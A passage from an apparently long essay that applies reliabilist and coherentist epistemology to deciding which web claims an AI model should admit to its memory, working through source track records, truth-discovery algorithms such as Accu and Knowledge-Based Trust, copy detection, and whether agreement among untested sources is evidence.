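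The number of possible wrong answers also matters. Goldman notes that a doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands is very unlikely to have guessed. If the register's errors were spread evenly over ten wrong years instead of two, the same record would give a ratio of 50 and a posterior of 72%, enough to pass the 60% gate. But real errors cluster, because clerks swap digits or write down the year of the contract. A designer who assumes an even spread will trust the source too much when it makes one of these common mistakes.

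### What reliable sources add to a store

A source with a good record can correct errors in a store. Suppose the ferry closed in 1931, but someone mistyped the date in the store. The register's claims about the opening, the tolls and the bus route are true, but a gate that relies on fit counts the same typing error against each of them. A gate that relies on the source admits all three. The store then contains the contradiction, so someone can notice it and check when the ferry closed.

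A fairly short record of accuracy can also be enough to admit a moderately surprising truth. With a uniform prior and errors that fall evenly on two wrong years, a source needs fourteen correct checks in a row to reach the likelihood ratio of 28.5 that the 1931 date requires. An opening in 1391 would require about 7,500 correct checks in a row.

Auditors can inspect a claim's provenance. Goldman calls process reliabilism a historical theory because it makes a belief's justification depend on how the belief came about. He contrasts it with theories that consider only the believer's present state, including the usual forms of coherentism. On a historical theory, people can be justified in believing something after they have forgotten the evidence for it. A designer should still have the assistant keep a record of its grounds, so that an auditor can look up the source of a claim and, on finding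 that a volume was badly copied, search for every other claim taken from it. If the assistant had instead admitted the claim because it fit with those already in the store, the auditor would have to reconstruct everything the store contained at the time.

### Which source has the record?

Goldman saw in 1979 that a process can be described more broadly or more narrowly, and that its reliability changes with the description. If the description is so narrow that it covers only one belief, the process is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. The problem of choosing the right description became known as the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who pressed it hardest, imagined Smith seeing a maple tree through a window on a sunny afternoon. The process could be described as perception, vision, vision in good light, or recognizing a maple from a certain distance, and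 there is no obvious reason to choose one description over the others.

Web sources raise the same difficulty. Suppose a local history site says that another bridge opened in 1928, a claim with a prior of 20%, and any errors are again split evenly between two wrong years. The figures below are invented and based on the uniform prior.

| What counts as the source | Right out of checked | Expected accuracy | Posterior for 1928 | Gate at 60% |
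|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site | 360 of 400 | 90% | 81% | Admit |
| The author | 30 of 50 | 60% | 42% | Reject |
| The author, on opening dates | 7 of 8 | 80% | 67% | Admit |
| This page | 0 of 0 | 50% | 33% | Reject |

Some reliabilists turn to common sense. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) describes a study in which the philosopher Martin Jönsson showed people clips from *CSI* and asked how a character had reached a conclusion. For twelve of the sixteen prompts, more than half chose the same verb. People's ratings of the processes' reliability also correlated strongly with their ratings of how justified the beliefs were. This suggests that ordinary judgments are less arbitrary than the problem implies, though a programmer would still have to decide whether to score sites or authors.

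A statistical reply by James Beebe suits a gate better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Beebe starts with the broadest type of information-processing procedure that produced the belief, then narrows it to the broadest subclass that no statistically relevant factor divides further. If an author's accuracy on opening dates differs from their accuracy on other subjects, the gate should keep separate records for the two. Critics object that this division may continue until each class contains only truths or only falsehoods, but in practice there are too few checked claims to divide the classes that far.

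One compromise is to use the broad record as the prior for the narrow one. The gate could count the site's 90% as ten checks of the author, nine right and one wrong. Adding the author's own 30 out of 50 gives 39 out of 60, or 65%. An author with one success in two checks would be at 83%, still close to the site's average. The choice of ten is somewhat arbitrary, but it has less effect as checks accumulate. Knowledge-Based Trust, a Google method for scoring web sources, handles the same difficulty by splitting large sources and merging small ones.

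### A reliable source with no evidence behind it

BonJour's best-known objection to reliabilism concerns a man named Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against having this power. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Simple process reliabilism counts the belief as justified. BonJour considered it irrational, because as far as Norman can tell, he has no way to know where the President is.

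Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman does have evidence against his power. If he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed beliefs popping into his head and later proving correct, but he hasn't. Beddor tests this reply with a baby Norman, who has had no time to gather such evidence. Beddor is inclined to regard the baby's clairvoyant beliefs as justified. The same reasoning can be applied at a gate. If an anonymous feed has made hundreds of claims on subjects the assistant routinely checks, and none has ever been confirmed, the lack of confirmation is evidence against the feed. It would be very weak evidence if the feed had started this morning.

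Goldman's 1979 theory allowed for counterevidence. His example is Jones, whose normally trustworthy parents tell him, falsely, that his memories of being seven are inventions. Jones ignores them and keeps his beliefs, which come from a reliable memory but are no longer justified. Goldman therefore added that a belief is justified only if no other reliable process available to the believer, such as properly weighing evidence they already have, would have led them to drop it. So process reliabilism does not support a gate that checks only the source. If the store holds a note that floodwater ruined the register's 1931 volume, the gate should take that note into account.

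Counterevidence can be mistaken, and Beddor argues that Goldman's condition handles this badly. In his example, a museum worker tells a visitor that a red-looking sculpture is actually white but lit by red lights, and then the curator explains that the worker was thinking of a different exhibit. The visitor should regain some confidence that the sculpture is red. But trusting the worker remains a reliable process the visitor could have used, so the condition still counts the belief as unjustified. An assistant that applied the condition literally would keep distrusting the 1931 volume even after a second note explained that the flood had damaged a different one.

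The distinction between being reliable and having evidence of reliability matters even more for a gate than for Norman. Suppose Rebecca reports heavy traffic on one highway and Umar reports clear roads on another. Rebecca is reliable and Umar isn't, but the driver has no reason to prefer either. Some versions of reliabilism imply that the driver is justified in believing only Rebecca. No program could apply that rule, because it would have the same information about both sources. A gate can use only measured reliability. This partly answers BonJour's objection, because the measurements are a reason to trust the source. However, the gate will also reject claims from accurate sources like Norman until somebody checks them. The assistant can reduce this loss by storing the claims without asserting them and comparing them with the facts later.

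### Sources that certify themselves

In Jonathan Vogel's example of bootstrapping, Roxanne believes her car's gas gauge without any prior reason to think it works. She sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she infers that the gauge was right this time. After many repetitions, she concludes that it is generally reliable. If the gauge does work, each step uses a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to imply that her conclusion is justified, although she has never checked the tank.

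The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other theories have this problem too. It arises whenever a method can justify beliefs before anyone is justified in trusting the method, and theories that rule this out seem to lead to widespread skepticism. One proposed remedy is to disallow any investigation that could never have counted against the hypothesis, which excludes Roxanne's because she used the gauge to check itself. Another, from Jonathan Weisberg, is to disallow reasoning in which the intermediate steps make the conclusion more probable than the original evidence did. This also excludes Roxanne's reasoning, because her intermediate step, that the tank was full each time the gauge read full, supports the gauge's reliability much more strongly than the readings alone do.

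An assistant could easily repeat Roxanne's mistake. Suppose it tests the register against ten stored dates, and seven agree. The register's expected accuracy is then 8/12, or 67%. But if four of the ten dates came from the register, they were bound to agree. Without them, the register is right in three of six checks, and its expected accuracy is 50%. If the register had supplied all the dates in a test of a hundred, its expected accuracy would be 99%. The first proposed remedy is never to check a source against claims that came from it, directly or through other entries. This is easy to program if each entry records its origin.

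### Other topics and later years

Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), a half-joking blog post, suggests finding economists who believed in the pre-Clovis settlement of the Americas when it was a fringe view, and trusting them on economics. It argues that if reasoning ability exists, someone who used it to sort good claims from bad in archaeology should be able to do so in economics.

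Whether a source's record on one subject carries over to another probably depends on why the source was right. Skill at weighing evidence might help with several subjects. But the register is accurate because an engineer was at the bridge when it opened, and that is no reason to trust the engineer's views on the ferry company's finances. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker similarly objects to treating testimony as a single category, since people are generally very reliable about which music they like and less so about politics.

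A source's interests can also differ from one subject to another. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The difference is a reason to treat company-sponsored conclusions separately, though it doesn't show which group was right. The roads department might be careful about opening dates but less candid about cost overruns.

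Records also go out of date. Matthew Frise points out that weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, so a reliabilist has to say which period counts. A gate can give old checks less weight. Suppose a site was right in nine of ten checks five years ago but only one of four this year, perhaps because somebody bought its name and reputation. Counting all the checks equally gives an expected accuracy of 69%, while halving the weight of a check for each year of its age gives 36%. However, this halving reduces the fourteen checks to the equivalent of little more than four, so an unchanged source would lose most of the credit it had earned. Rapid discounting makes more sense for a website that can change hands overnight than for a bound register that nobody has altered since 1940.

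### Reading the record without seeing the process

Goldman describes a listener who sits in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby names the make and color of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on opening their eyes and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded. An assistant that knows only a source's record is like a listener who can't open their eyes. The assistant may know that the source's last twenty descriptions were correct, but it can't check whether the source can still observe what it describes.

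The assistant therefore has to assume that the same process produced the past claims and the new one. If a website replaces its archivist with a program that invents plausible dates, its track record stays excellent until enough of the new dates fail a check. Designers can shorten this delay by giving the gate evidence of how claims were produced, such as a named author, a scan of the original page, or a notice that the site has changed its methods. Somebody could falsify this evidence, as they could a provenance label.

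A source's track record also covers only claims that somebody could check, and these may be the easy ones. The register could be accurate for bridges with a date carved in the stone, which the clerk only had to copy, but inaccurate for bridges without one, where the assistant needs the register most.

The gate is a process too, and its designers can measure its reliability directly. They could draw a random sample of eighty admitted claims and pay an archivist to investigate each one. If sixty were true, the gate's expected precision would be 61/82, or 74%. The sample must include bridges with no carved date, even though those will take the archivist longest.

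## The case for estimating claims and sources together

An archivist can investigate eighty claims, but most web pages make no claim that anyone has ever checked. Database researchers can still estimate how accurate such sources are, using algorithms called truth discovery. The researchers reason that a source is accurate if its claims are true, and that a claim is probably true if accurate sources make it. A program can guess the accuracy of every source, use the guesses to judge the claims, use those judgments to revise the guesses, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. By comparing the sources with one another, it estimates both which claims are true and how accurate each source is.

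### From TruthFinder to Accu

The simplest way to settle a conflict between sources is by majority vote, but this gives a gossip site as much influence as the engineer's register. TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu presented in 2007, was an early algorithm that weighted each source's vote by its accuracy and estimated that accuracy from the results of the vote. It calculates the probability that a claim is true as the probability that at least one of the sources making it is right.

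Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), point out that this formula ignores the sources that disagree. If the register and the hobbyist are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives both 1931 and 1936 a probability of 80%, although the bridge opened only once. TruthFinder shrinks its scores by a fixed factor to compensate, but in a test on online bookstores, one version of it still put the stores' average accuracy at 91%, while a check against the books' covers put it at 54%.

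The 2009 paper's own model, Accu, counts the dissenters too. It assumes that each question has one true answer and *n* possible false ones. A source with accuracy *A* gives the true answer with probability *A*, and gives any particular false answer with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. Each source then has a vote with the weight

ln(*nA* / (1 − *A*))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio from the earlier examples, for a source whose errors fall evenly on *n* wrong answers. Taking logarithms lets the program add the votes for an answer instead of multiplying the ratios. Adding them is valid only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning nothing links them except the truth of what they report.

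With ten possible false values, a source that is right 80% of the time has a vote of 3.69, and one that is right 60% of the time has a vote of 2.71. Two of the weaker sources that agree therefore outvote the better one, by 5.42 to 3.69. If no other source gives a date, their answer has a probability of 82% and the better source's answer has 15%. Agreement counts this much because the sources are assumed to err independently, and two that do will seldom pick the same wrong year out of ten. Its weight therefore depends on the designer's choice of *n*, the number of possible false values. If only one wrong year were possible, the votes would be 1.39 and 0.41, and the better source would outvote three of the weaker ones.

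The whole algorithm, leaving out copying for now, has four steps:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. For each question, add up the votes for each answer and convert the totals to probabilities that sum to 1.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Return to step 2 with the new accuracies, and stop when they no longer change.

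### Two rounds by hand

Suppose the assistant has opening dates for three bridges from three sources, and nobody has checked any of them. Only the third bridge's date is disputed.

| Bridge | Engineer's register | Local newspaper | Hobbyist's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bridge | 1912 | 1912 | 1912 |
| Mill Bridge | 1924 | 1924 | 1921 |
| River Bridge | 1931 | No date | 1936 |

In the first round every vote weighs 3.69, so the result is the same as a simple count. The register and the newspaper win on Mill Bridge. River Bridge is a tie, so each of its two dates gets 45%, with the remaining 10% spread over nine years that no source mentioned. The program then averages the probabilities of each source's answers. In the second round the register's vote weighs 3.73, the newspaper's 6.49 and the hobbyist's 2.27.

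| Estimate | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Bridge opened in 1924 | 97% | Over 99% |
| River Bridge opened in 1931 | 45% | 69% |
| River Bridge opened in 1936 | 45% | 16% |
| Register's accuracy | 81% | 90% |
| Newspaper's accuracy | 99% | Over 99% |
| Hobbyist's accuracy | 49% | 39% |

The hobbyist lost the argument about River Bridge because the newspaper agreed with the register about Mill Bridge. No archivist was involved, and the newspaper didn't mention River Bridge. Joint estimation is attractive mainly because a disagreement on one subject can help settle a disagreement on another, and every new source adds information about the old ones.

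Accu takes two shortcuts in this example. It rates the newspaper 99% accurate from only two dates, because it doesn't correct for short records, as the last section did by adding an imaginary success and failure. It also starts by treating every candidate year as equally likely, which ignores the evidence about the ferry. If the assistant used the earlier priors in both rounds, with 5% for 1931, 50% for 1936 and the other 45% spread over the remaining nine years, the second round would give 1936 a probability of 85% and 1931 only 11%. Joint estimation determines how much weight each source gets, but a designer still has to account for how well each claim fits the store.

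### Copied errors

Now suppose somebody copies the hobbyist's page to a second website, and the assistant treats the copy as a fourth source. In the first round, the vote on Mill Bridge is tied, and 1936 wins on River Bridge with 97%. That result makes the hobbyist and the copy look accurate, so their votes count for more in the second round, and their date for Mill Bridge, 1921, wins with 87%.

| Estimated accuracy | Register | Newspaper | Hobbyist | Copy |
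|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 51% | 75% | 82% | 82% |
| After round 2 | 38% | 56% | 95% | 95% |

One copied page has reversed the ranking of the sources. A simple vote would have left Mill Bridge tied, so estimating the sources' accuracy made the result worse. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where 80% of sources were copiers. Methods that weighted sources by accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple vote.

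They detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. Two good sources will often agree because both are right, so agreement on true answers is weak evidence of copying. Two sources rarely give the same false answer unless one took it from the other. The table uses the settings from their bookstore test: an error rate of 20%, a hundred possible false answers, and copiers that copy 80% of what they publish.

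| What two sources do on one question | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | Multiplies them by 1.2 |
| Give the same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.16 | Multiplies them by 400 |
| Give different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | Divides them by 5 |

The program starts with a 20% chance that any two sources are linked. A single shared mistake raises this to 99%, while ten shared true answers raise it only to 61%, and adding two disagreements to those ten lowers it to 6%. The program then reduces the copier's vote but doesn't remove it completely, because a copier may have found some of its answers independently. In the bridge example, cutting the copy's vote to a fifth puts 1931 back in the lead in the second round, at 50% to 35%.

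The factor of 400 holds only if errors are evenly spread. If half of all mistakes about a bridge come from writing down the year of the contract, two independent clerks will often make the same mistake, and a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by only about 16. Dong and colleagues offer an extension for this case, but it requires knowing which mistakes are common.

Copying is hard to detect without knowing which answers are false, and false answers are hard to identify without discounting copies. The program therefore estimates copying, true answers, and source accuracy in the same loop. In the paper's example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five, and two others copy from a source that is mostly wrong. Simple voting gets three of the employers wrong. In the first round, the program assigns an 87% probability to copying between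 the accurate source and an independent source, because they share three answers. After it tentatively accepts those answers as true, that probability drops to 18% in the basic version of the model, which still flags likely copying among the other three sources. The full model gets all five employers right by the fourth round.

The bookstore data had 24,364 listings from 877 stores, and the task was to find each book's authors. On a hundred books whose covers the researchers had checked, simple voting was right 71% of the time. Weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, and Accu, which adds copy detection, reached 87%. The ten stores that others copied most listed 460 books each on average, compared with 28 for a typical store. Being widely copied was no sign of quality, since a vote among those ten alone was right only 58% of the time.

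A source can also depend on another by deliberately contradicting it. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) describes such a source, which cancels the other's vote in a simple count. Searching for shared mistakes would not reveal this dependence.

### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

The largest published test of joint estimation came from Google. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to 2.8 billion triples that 16 extraction programs had collected from more than two billion web pages. It estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

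At that scale, the programs that read the pages introduce more errors than the pages contain. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) reports that only one of 25 false triples examined in the project's predecessor was a claim the page actually made. The others came from errors such as confusing a Broadway show with the novel of the same name. A system that attributes all 25 errors to the pages will underestimate the reliability of good ones.

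Knowledge-Based Trust therefore estimates separately whether a page makes a claim and whether the claim is true. In the paper's example, four of eight pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs of varying quality read the pages and produce twelve votes for each country. The model estimates how often each program misses a claim or invents one. It can then discard most of the "Kenya" readings as errors by the two worst programs, which leaves the true count of four pages to two. If each page is right 60% of the time, each has the vote of 2.71 computed above, and the model gives "American" a probability of 99.5%.

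Small sources were the other difficulty, since 74% of pages yielded fewer than five triples. The system merged these pages with others from the same website and, for speed, split any source with more than 10,000 triples. Merging halved the gap between predicted probabilities and the actual share of true triples.

Popularity and accuracy were almost unrelated when the researchers compared trust scores with PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance from the links pointing to it. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, and all were in the bottom half by estimated trustworthiness. The researchers also inspected 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9, sampling ten triples from each, and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank score above 0.5. The other 15 sites failed because their triples were trivial, off the site's topic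 or badly extracted, not because their facts were wrong. The inspection covered only high scorers, so it doesn't show how many accurate sites the method had given low scores.

The system made two simplifications that matter for an assistant. It did not look for copied pages, because comparing every pair among billions of sources would have taken too much computation. It also assumed that each question has one true answer, which works for opening dates but not for the names of a bridge's engineers. The same assumption caused 13 of 20 sampled cases in which the system's predecessor rejected a true triple. Researchers now often treat the two kinds of question separately. For example, *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) uses two datasets that allow several true answers and one that allows only a single true answer.

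### What known facts added

Knowledge-Based Trust normally gave every source a starting accuracy of 0.8. A second version instead set each source's starting accuracy to the share of its triples that matched Freebase, a public knowledge graph that people had largely verified by hand. Freebase served as an anchor, a body of claims trusted for reasons other than their agreement with the rest.

The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a system ranks true triples above false ones and is 1 for a perfect ranking. Only 11.5% of the labeled triples were true, so a random ranking would score about 0.115.

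| Starting accuracy | Single-layer model | Multi-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every source | 0.454 | 0.439 |
| Share confirmed by Freebase | 0.630 | 0.693 |

The single-layer model treats each combination of page and extraction program as one source, while the multi-layer model separates the page's errors from the program's. Without Freebase, the multi-layer model ranked triples slightly worse than the single-layer model, but its probabilities were better calibrated. Using Freebase as an anchor improved the ranking much more than the extra layer did.

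It is unclear how much of this improvement would carry over to new facts, because Freebase also supplied the labels for the scoring. *Knowledge-Based Trust* does not describe holding back any labels for the test, and *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* says that the same standard was used both to set the sources' starting accuracy and to score the results. The overlap matters most for small sources. In the earlier paper, half of the sources supplied a single triple. If Freebase confirms that triple, the source starts with an accuracy of 100%, which raises the probability of the same triple that the test then scores.

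The predecessor's results give some idea of the size of the effect. Its score rose from 0.499 to 0.589 when the researchers used all the Freebase labels to set the sources' starting accuracies, but only to 0.511 when they used a tenth of the labels, so that at most a tenth of the scored triples had contributed to the start. Part of that difference is legitimate, since fewer labels also give fewer sources an informed starting value. But after the researchers filtered out poor sources and grouped small ones, adding Freebase raised the score only from 0.552 to 0.557, and they attributed some of the larger gain to overfitting. The published jumps to 0.630 and 0.693 probably overstate how much an anchor would help with claims outside it.

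The scoring also had a flaw that worked against the system. If Freebase listed one value for a question, the researchers counted every other value as false. Of 20 triples that were counted as false but that the predecessor had given a probability of 1, ten were correct or defensible answers missing from Freebase. An assistant that tests sources against its own store will make the same mistake wherever the store is incomplete.

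### Whether an unanchored record is only coherence

In the bridge example, the register ended the second round with an estimated accuracy of 90%. In the last section, a similar figure came from comparing the register with verified dates. Here it came from comparing the register with two other sources, after giving more weight to whichever source agreed with the rest, and nobody looked at a bridge. Roxanne could have checked her gas gauge by opening the tank, but this program has no observation to check its estimates against.

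Accu's structure would be familiar to a coherentist, and when each question has only one possible wrong answer, it even has the same mirror-image problem as Thagard's constraints. If one solution rates some sources 80% accurate and others 30%, a second solution that reverses which answers are true and rates the same sources 20% and 70% accurate fits the data equally well. Accu arrives at the first solution only because it starts every source at an accuracy of 0.8. That starting value gives sources a little credibility before any evidence, much as weak foundationalists do for observations.

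With more possible wrong answers, the exchange no longer works, because correct sources agree with each other while errors are spread over several answers. This is an advantage over a bare test of coherence, and it can hold even when the sources are very poor. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava prove that, among equally accurate independent sources, the answer with the most votes is the most probable one as long as the error rate is below *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of equally likely wrong answers. With ten wrong answers, the sources could be wrong 90% of the time and the most popular answer would still be the most probable.

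The theorem assumes that sources are independent and their errors scattered, and agreement alone cannot establish either. The copied page broke both conditions, and the program's answer became more confident and less accurate with each round. An unanchored track record is therefore an indirect measure of coherence, combined with an assumption about how sources err. Someone who knows that three county archives compiled their records separately has good reason to accept that assumption, but the reason comes from knowing how the archives work.

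A version without probabilities has the same limit. Paolo Liberatore, a computer scientist who studies how to merge conflicting beliefs, has explored a method in which a program starts with an assumed ranking of the sources, uses it to merge their claims, and compares the result with each source's original claims. If the result contradicts the assumed ranking, the program discards that ranking.

The three original bridge sources illustrate what such a check can rule out. Suppose the higher-ranked source wins each conflict, and the program ranks the register first, the hobbyist second and the newspaper third. The merged result keeps both of the newspaper's dates but only one of the hobbyist's three, so the hobbyist shouldn't rank above the newspaper. Swapping those two produces a ranking that passes the check. But the ranking of hobbyist, newspaper, register also passes, because it keeps all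 of the hobbyist's dates, half of the newspaper's and a third of the register's. The check has excluded the first ranking and left two opposite ones, and a single verified date for Mill Bridge would decide between them.

Joint estimation can still help a coherentist. The weights in the earlier constraint example were invented. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that truth discovery supplies the weights such calculations need, and that formal methods researchers have not adopted it.

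### Language models as sources

The independence assumption is especially doubtful when the sources are language-model agents, since many agents run on the same model and share its errors. Berti-Equille, who had co-written the paper on copying seventeen years earlier, returned to the problem in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026). She had 13 agents answer 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Six agents ran on one weak model and were right 43% to 49% of the time, while four ran on a stronger model and were right 76% to 83% of the time.

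A simple vote got 62% of the questions right. Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that estimates observers' error rates from their answers, got 50%. It ranked the six weak agents as the most reliable and agreed with their most common answer on 98.8% of questions. Accu got 53%, even with its copy detection. Dawid–Skene beat the simple vote by 99.2% to 97.8% on simulated agents that erred independently, so the agents' shared errors caused its poor result, not the calculation.

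Berti-Equille explains why looking for shared mistakes fails here. When the linked agents are the largest group, their answers become the program's working estimate of the truth. Their shared mistakes then look like shared correct answers, so the program does not discount them. She confirmed this on a set of school science questions by adding artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer. Detection from shared mistakes left accuracy at about 46%.

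Her own method uses provenance, dividing each agent's vote by the number of agents that run on the same model, so a family of six counts about as much as one agent. The weighting doesn't depend on any estimate of the truth, and it kept accuracy at about 86% in the test with artificial agents. On the original MMLU questions it raised accuracy from 62% to 72% without any labels, and a related version that groups agents by how often they agree ranked them almost exactly by their true accuracy. On 10,000 questions the gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 70.7%.

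However, discounting a group's answers also discounts the correct ones. Berti-Equille tried hundreds of smaller combinations of the agents. On MMLU, her method beat the simple vote in 98% of random combinations where the largest family was not the most accurate, and lost in 84% of those where it was. She tested two statistics for telling these cases apart without labels, but neither was reliable, so the pattern of agreement alone did not show whether a group was repeating an error or a correct answer.

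A few checked answers helped more than any refinement of the method. Choosing the agent that did best on 20 labeled questions gave 80.5% accuracy on MMLU, compared with 71.1% for her method without labels, and also beat every method of combining answers on two of the other three benchmarks. But when she fixed up to 20% of the answers at their known values and ran the joint estimate as usual, accuracy on the remaining MMLU questions changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. Each known answer added only one observation to an agent's record, which still consisted mostly of judgments that the group had shaped.

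A designer with a few verified dates should therefore use them to score the sources directly before adding the dates to a large joint estimate. Choosing a single best source is harder for the roads department than on a multiple-choice test, though, because the register doesn't cover every bridge. The department could score the register and the newspaper on the verified dates, weight their votes by those scores, and divide the votes of sites that share an origin.

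Timing is another obstacle. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) observes that joint estimation and copy correction process all the claims at once, while a live memory has to decide on each new entry as it arrives. The bookstore calculation took about three minutes in 2009, which is fast enough for a nightly job but too slow for a conversation. The assistant could run the joint estimate overnight and use the resulting accuracies in its gate the next day. A page that appeared that morning would still have no accuracy estimate, so the gate would have to use a default.

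## Whether agreement is evidence of truth when sources are untested

Suppose ten web pages appear on the same morning, all saying that the bridge opened in 1931. Nobody has checked any of the pages before, so the assistant can rely only on their agreement. A simple admission rule might accept any claim that enough pages repeat. C. I. Lewis and BonJour disagreed about witnesses in the same position.

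### Lewis and BonJour on witnesses

Lewis argued in 1946 that when "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" agree, their agreement can make an improbable story very probable, even if each report alone supports it only slightly. He reasoned that a false witness can choose among a great many false stories, so several false witnesses would be very unlikely to choose the same one. He compared this to drawing repeatedly from a very large number of marbles and getting the only white one every time.

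According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis held that if a report had no credibility to begin with, no amount of agreement with other reports would give it any. BonJour accepted the witness example but thought it showed that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation.

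On BonJour's view, an AI system can rely on agreement between its sources as long as they are independent, but Lewis's view also requires some reason to think that each source is better than a guess.

### Why worthless reports stay worthless

The philosopher Michael Huemer gave a probabilistic argument against BonJour in 1997, and Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, extended it. Let *A* be the claim that the bridge opened in 1931, and let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be two pages' reports of it. The argument makes two assumptions:

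- **Conditional independence.** As in Accu, nothing links the two reports except whether *A* is true. So P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *A*) = P(*E*₂ | *A*), and the same holds if *A* is false.
- **No individual credibility.** Either report alone leaves the probability of *A* where it was. So P(*A* | *E*₁) = P(*A*), and the same holds for *E*₂.

The conclusion follows in four steps:

1. By Bayes's rule, a report that doesn't change the probability of *A* has a likelihood ratio of 1. Each report is therefore as probable if *A* is false as if it is true.
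2. By conditional independence, the probability of getting both reports if *A* is true is P(*E*₁ | *A*) × P(*E*₂ | *A*). If *A* is false, it is P(*E*₁ | not *A*) × P(*E*₂ | not *A*).
3. By step 1, these two products are equal, so the likelihood ratio for the pair is 1 × 1 = 1.
4. The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds, and P(*A* | *E*₁, *E*₂) = P(*A*).

The same steps work for a thousand reports. Olsson proves a similar result for reports that differ but support each other, such as "the bridge opened in 1931" and "toll income began in 1931". If neither report is any evidence for its own claim, together they don't change the probability that both claims are true.

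BonJour's mistake is easy to make because agreement between random guesses is surprising. If two pages each give a year chosen at random from ten, the chance that both give 1931 is only 1%, but it is 1% whether or not the bridge opened that year. Reliability can explain the agreement only if there was some chance beforehand that the pages were reliable, and in that case each page alone was already weak evidence.

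Defenders of BonJour have questioned both assumptions. William Roche suggests that BonJour, in saying that reports lack credibility, meant only that a claim has a 50% probability of being true given a single report of it. But a report that raises a claim's probability from 10% to 50% has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it is considerable evidence for the claim.

In *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, Duddy (2014) shows that the proof does not apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. Suppose each page would say the bridge opened in 1931 whether or not it did. Each also names the person who cut the ribbon, who was equally likely to be any of ten local dignitaries. If the bridge did open that year, both pages name the right person. If it didn't, each picks one of the ten at random. A single page that names the mayor is no evidence for 1931, because it had a 10% chance of doing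 so either way. But the chance that both name the mayor is 10% if the date is right and 1% if it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio for the pair is 10. Conditional independence fails because the pages have a second connection to the facts besides the date. Copying would also make the names match, so the assistant has to rule it out before treating the match as evidence.

Huemer (2007), in *Weak bayesian coherentism*, derives a condition under which two sources without individual credibility can still raise the probability of what they agree on. By 2011 he thought his earlier refutation of coherentism was mistaken, and *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* summarizes his case that probability theory does not refute it. He replaced the refutation's assumptions about independence and lack of credibility. Independence now means that, given the first report, the second is more probable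 if *A* is true than if it is false. A lack of credibility now means that a report leaves the probability of *A* unchanged if the other source does not confirm it.

On these definitions, agreement raises the probability of *A*, but each report must also have some credibility in the original sense. Confirmation by the second source would raise the probability of *A* above its level after the first report, so a failure to confirm must lower it. That failure returns the probability exactly to the prior, so the first report must already have raised it above the prior. Huemer's version therefore does not help a gate whose sources are no better than chance.

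### When each report is worth a little

Agreement is much stronger evidence in Lewis's own case, where each report has slight credibility. Suppose the 1931 date has a prior probability of 10%, and each page, like the hobbyist's, has a likelihood ratio of 2.

| Reports of 1931 | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2, independent | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3, independent | 8 to 9 | 47% |
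| 4, independent | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 10, independent | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |
| 10 copies of one report | 2 to 9 | 18% |

A system with a 60% threshold for admission would accept the date after four independent pages agreed on it. Copies of those pages add no evidence, because a copyist would have repeated the date whether it was right or wrong.

When one source may have copied another, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, but it is still evidence. Suppose, as with the hobbyist, that a page gives 1931 with probability 0.6 if the date is true and 0.3 if it is false, and that there is an even chance that the second page copied the first. The second page then agrees with probability 0.8 if the date is true and 0.65 if it is false. The likelihood ratio for its agreement drops from 2 to 1.23, and the two pages together raise the probability of the date to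 21%, compared with 31% if they were independent.

Lewis thought nobody needed to know how credible the reports were, as long as they had some credibility. Olsson objects that the result depends on how much they have. If each page had a likelihood ratio of 1.05, ten independent pages would raise the date's probability from 10% to only 15%, and the gate would need 54 of them to reach 60%. Untested pages can also be worse than guesses. If each were twice as likely to give 1931 when it was false as when it was true, ten of them would lower the probability to about 0.01%. So when ten untested pages agree, the claim could be almost certainly true, almost certainly false, or anything in between.

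### Two ways to measure coherence

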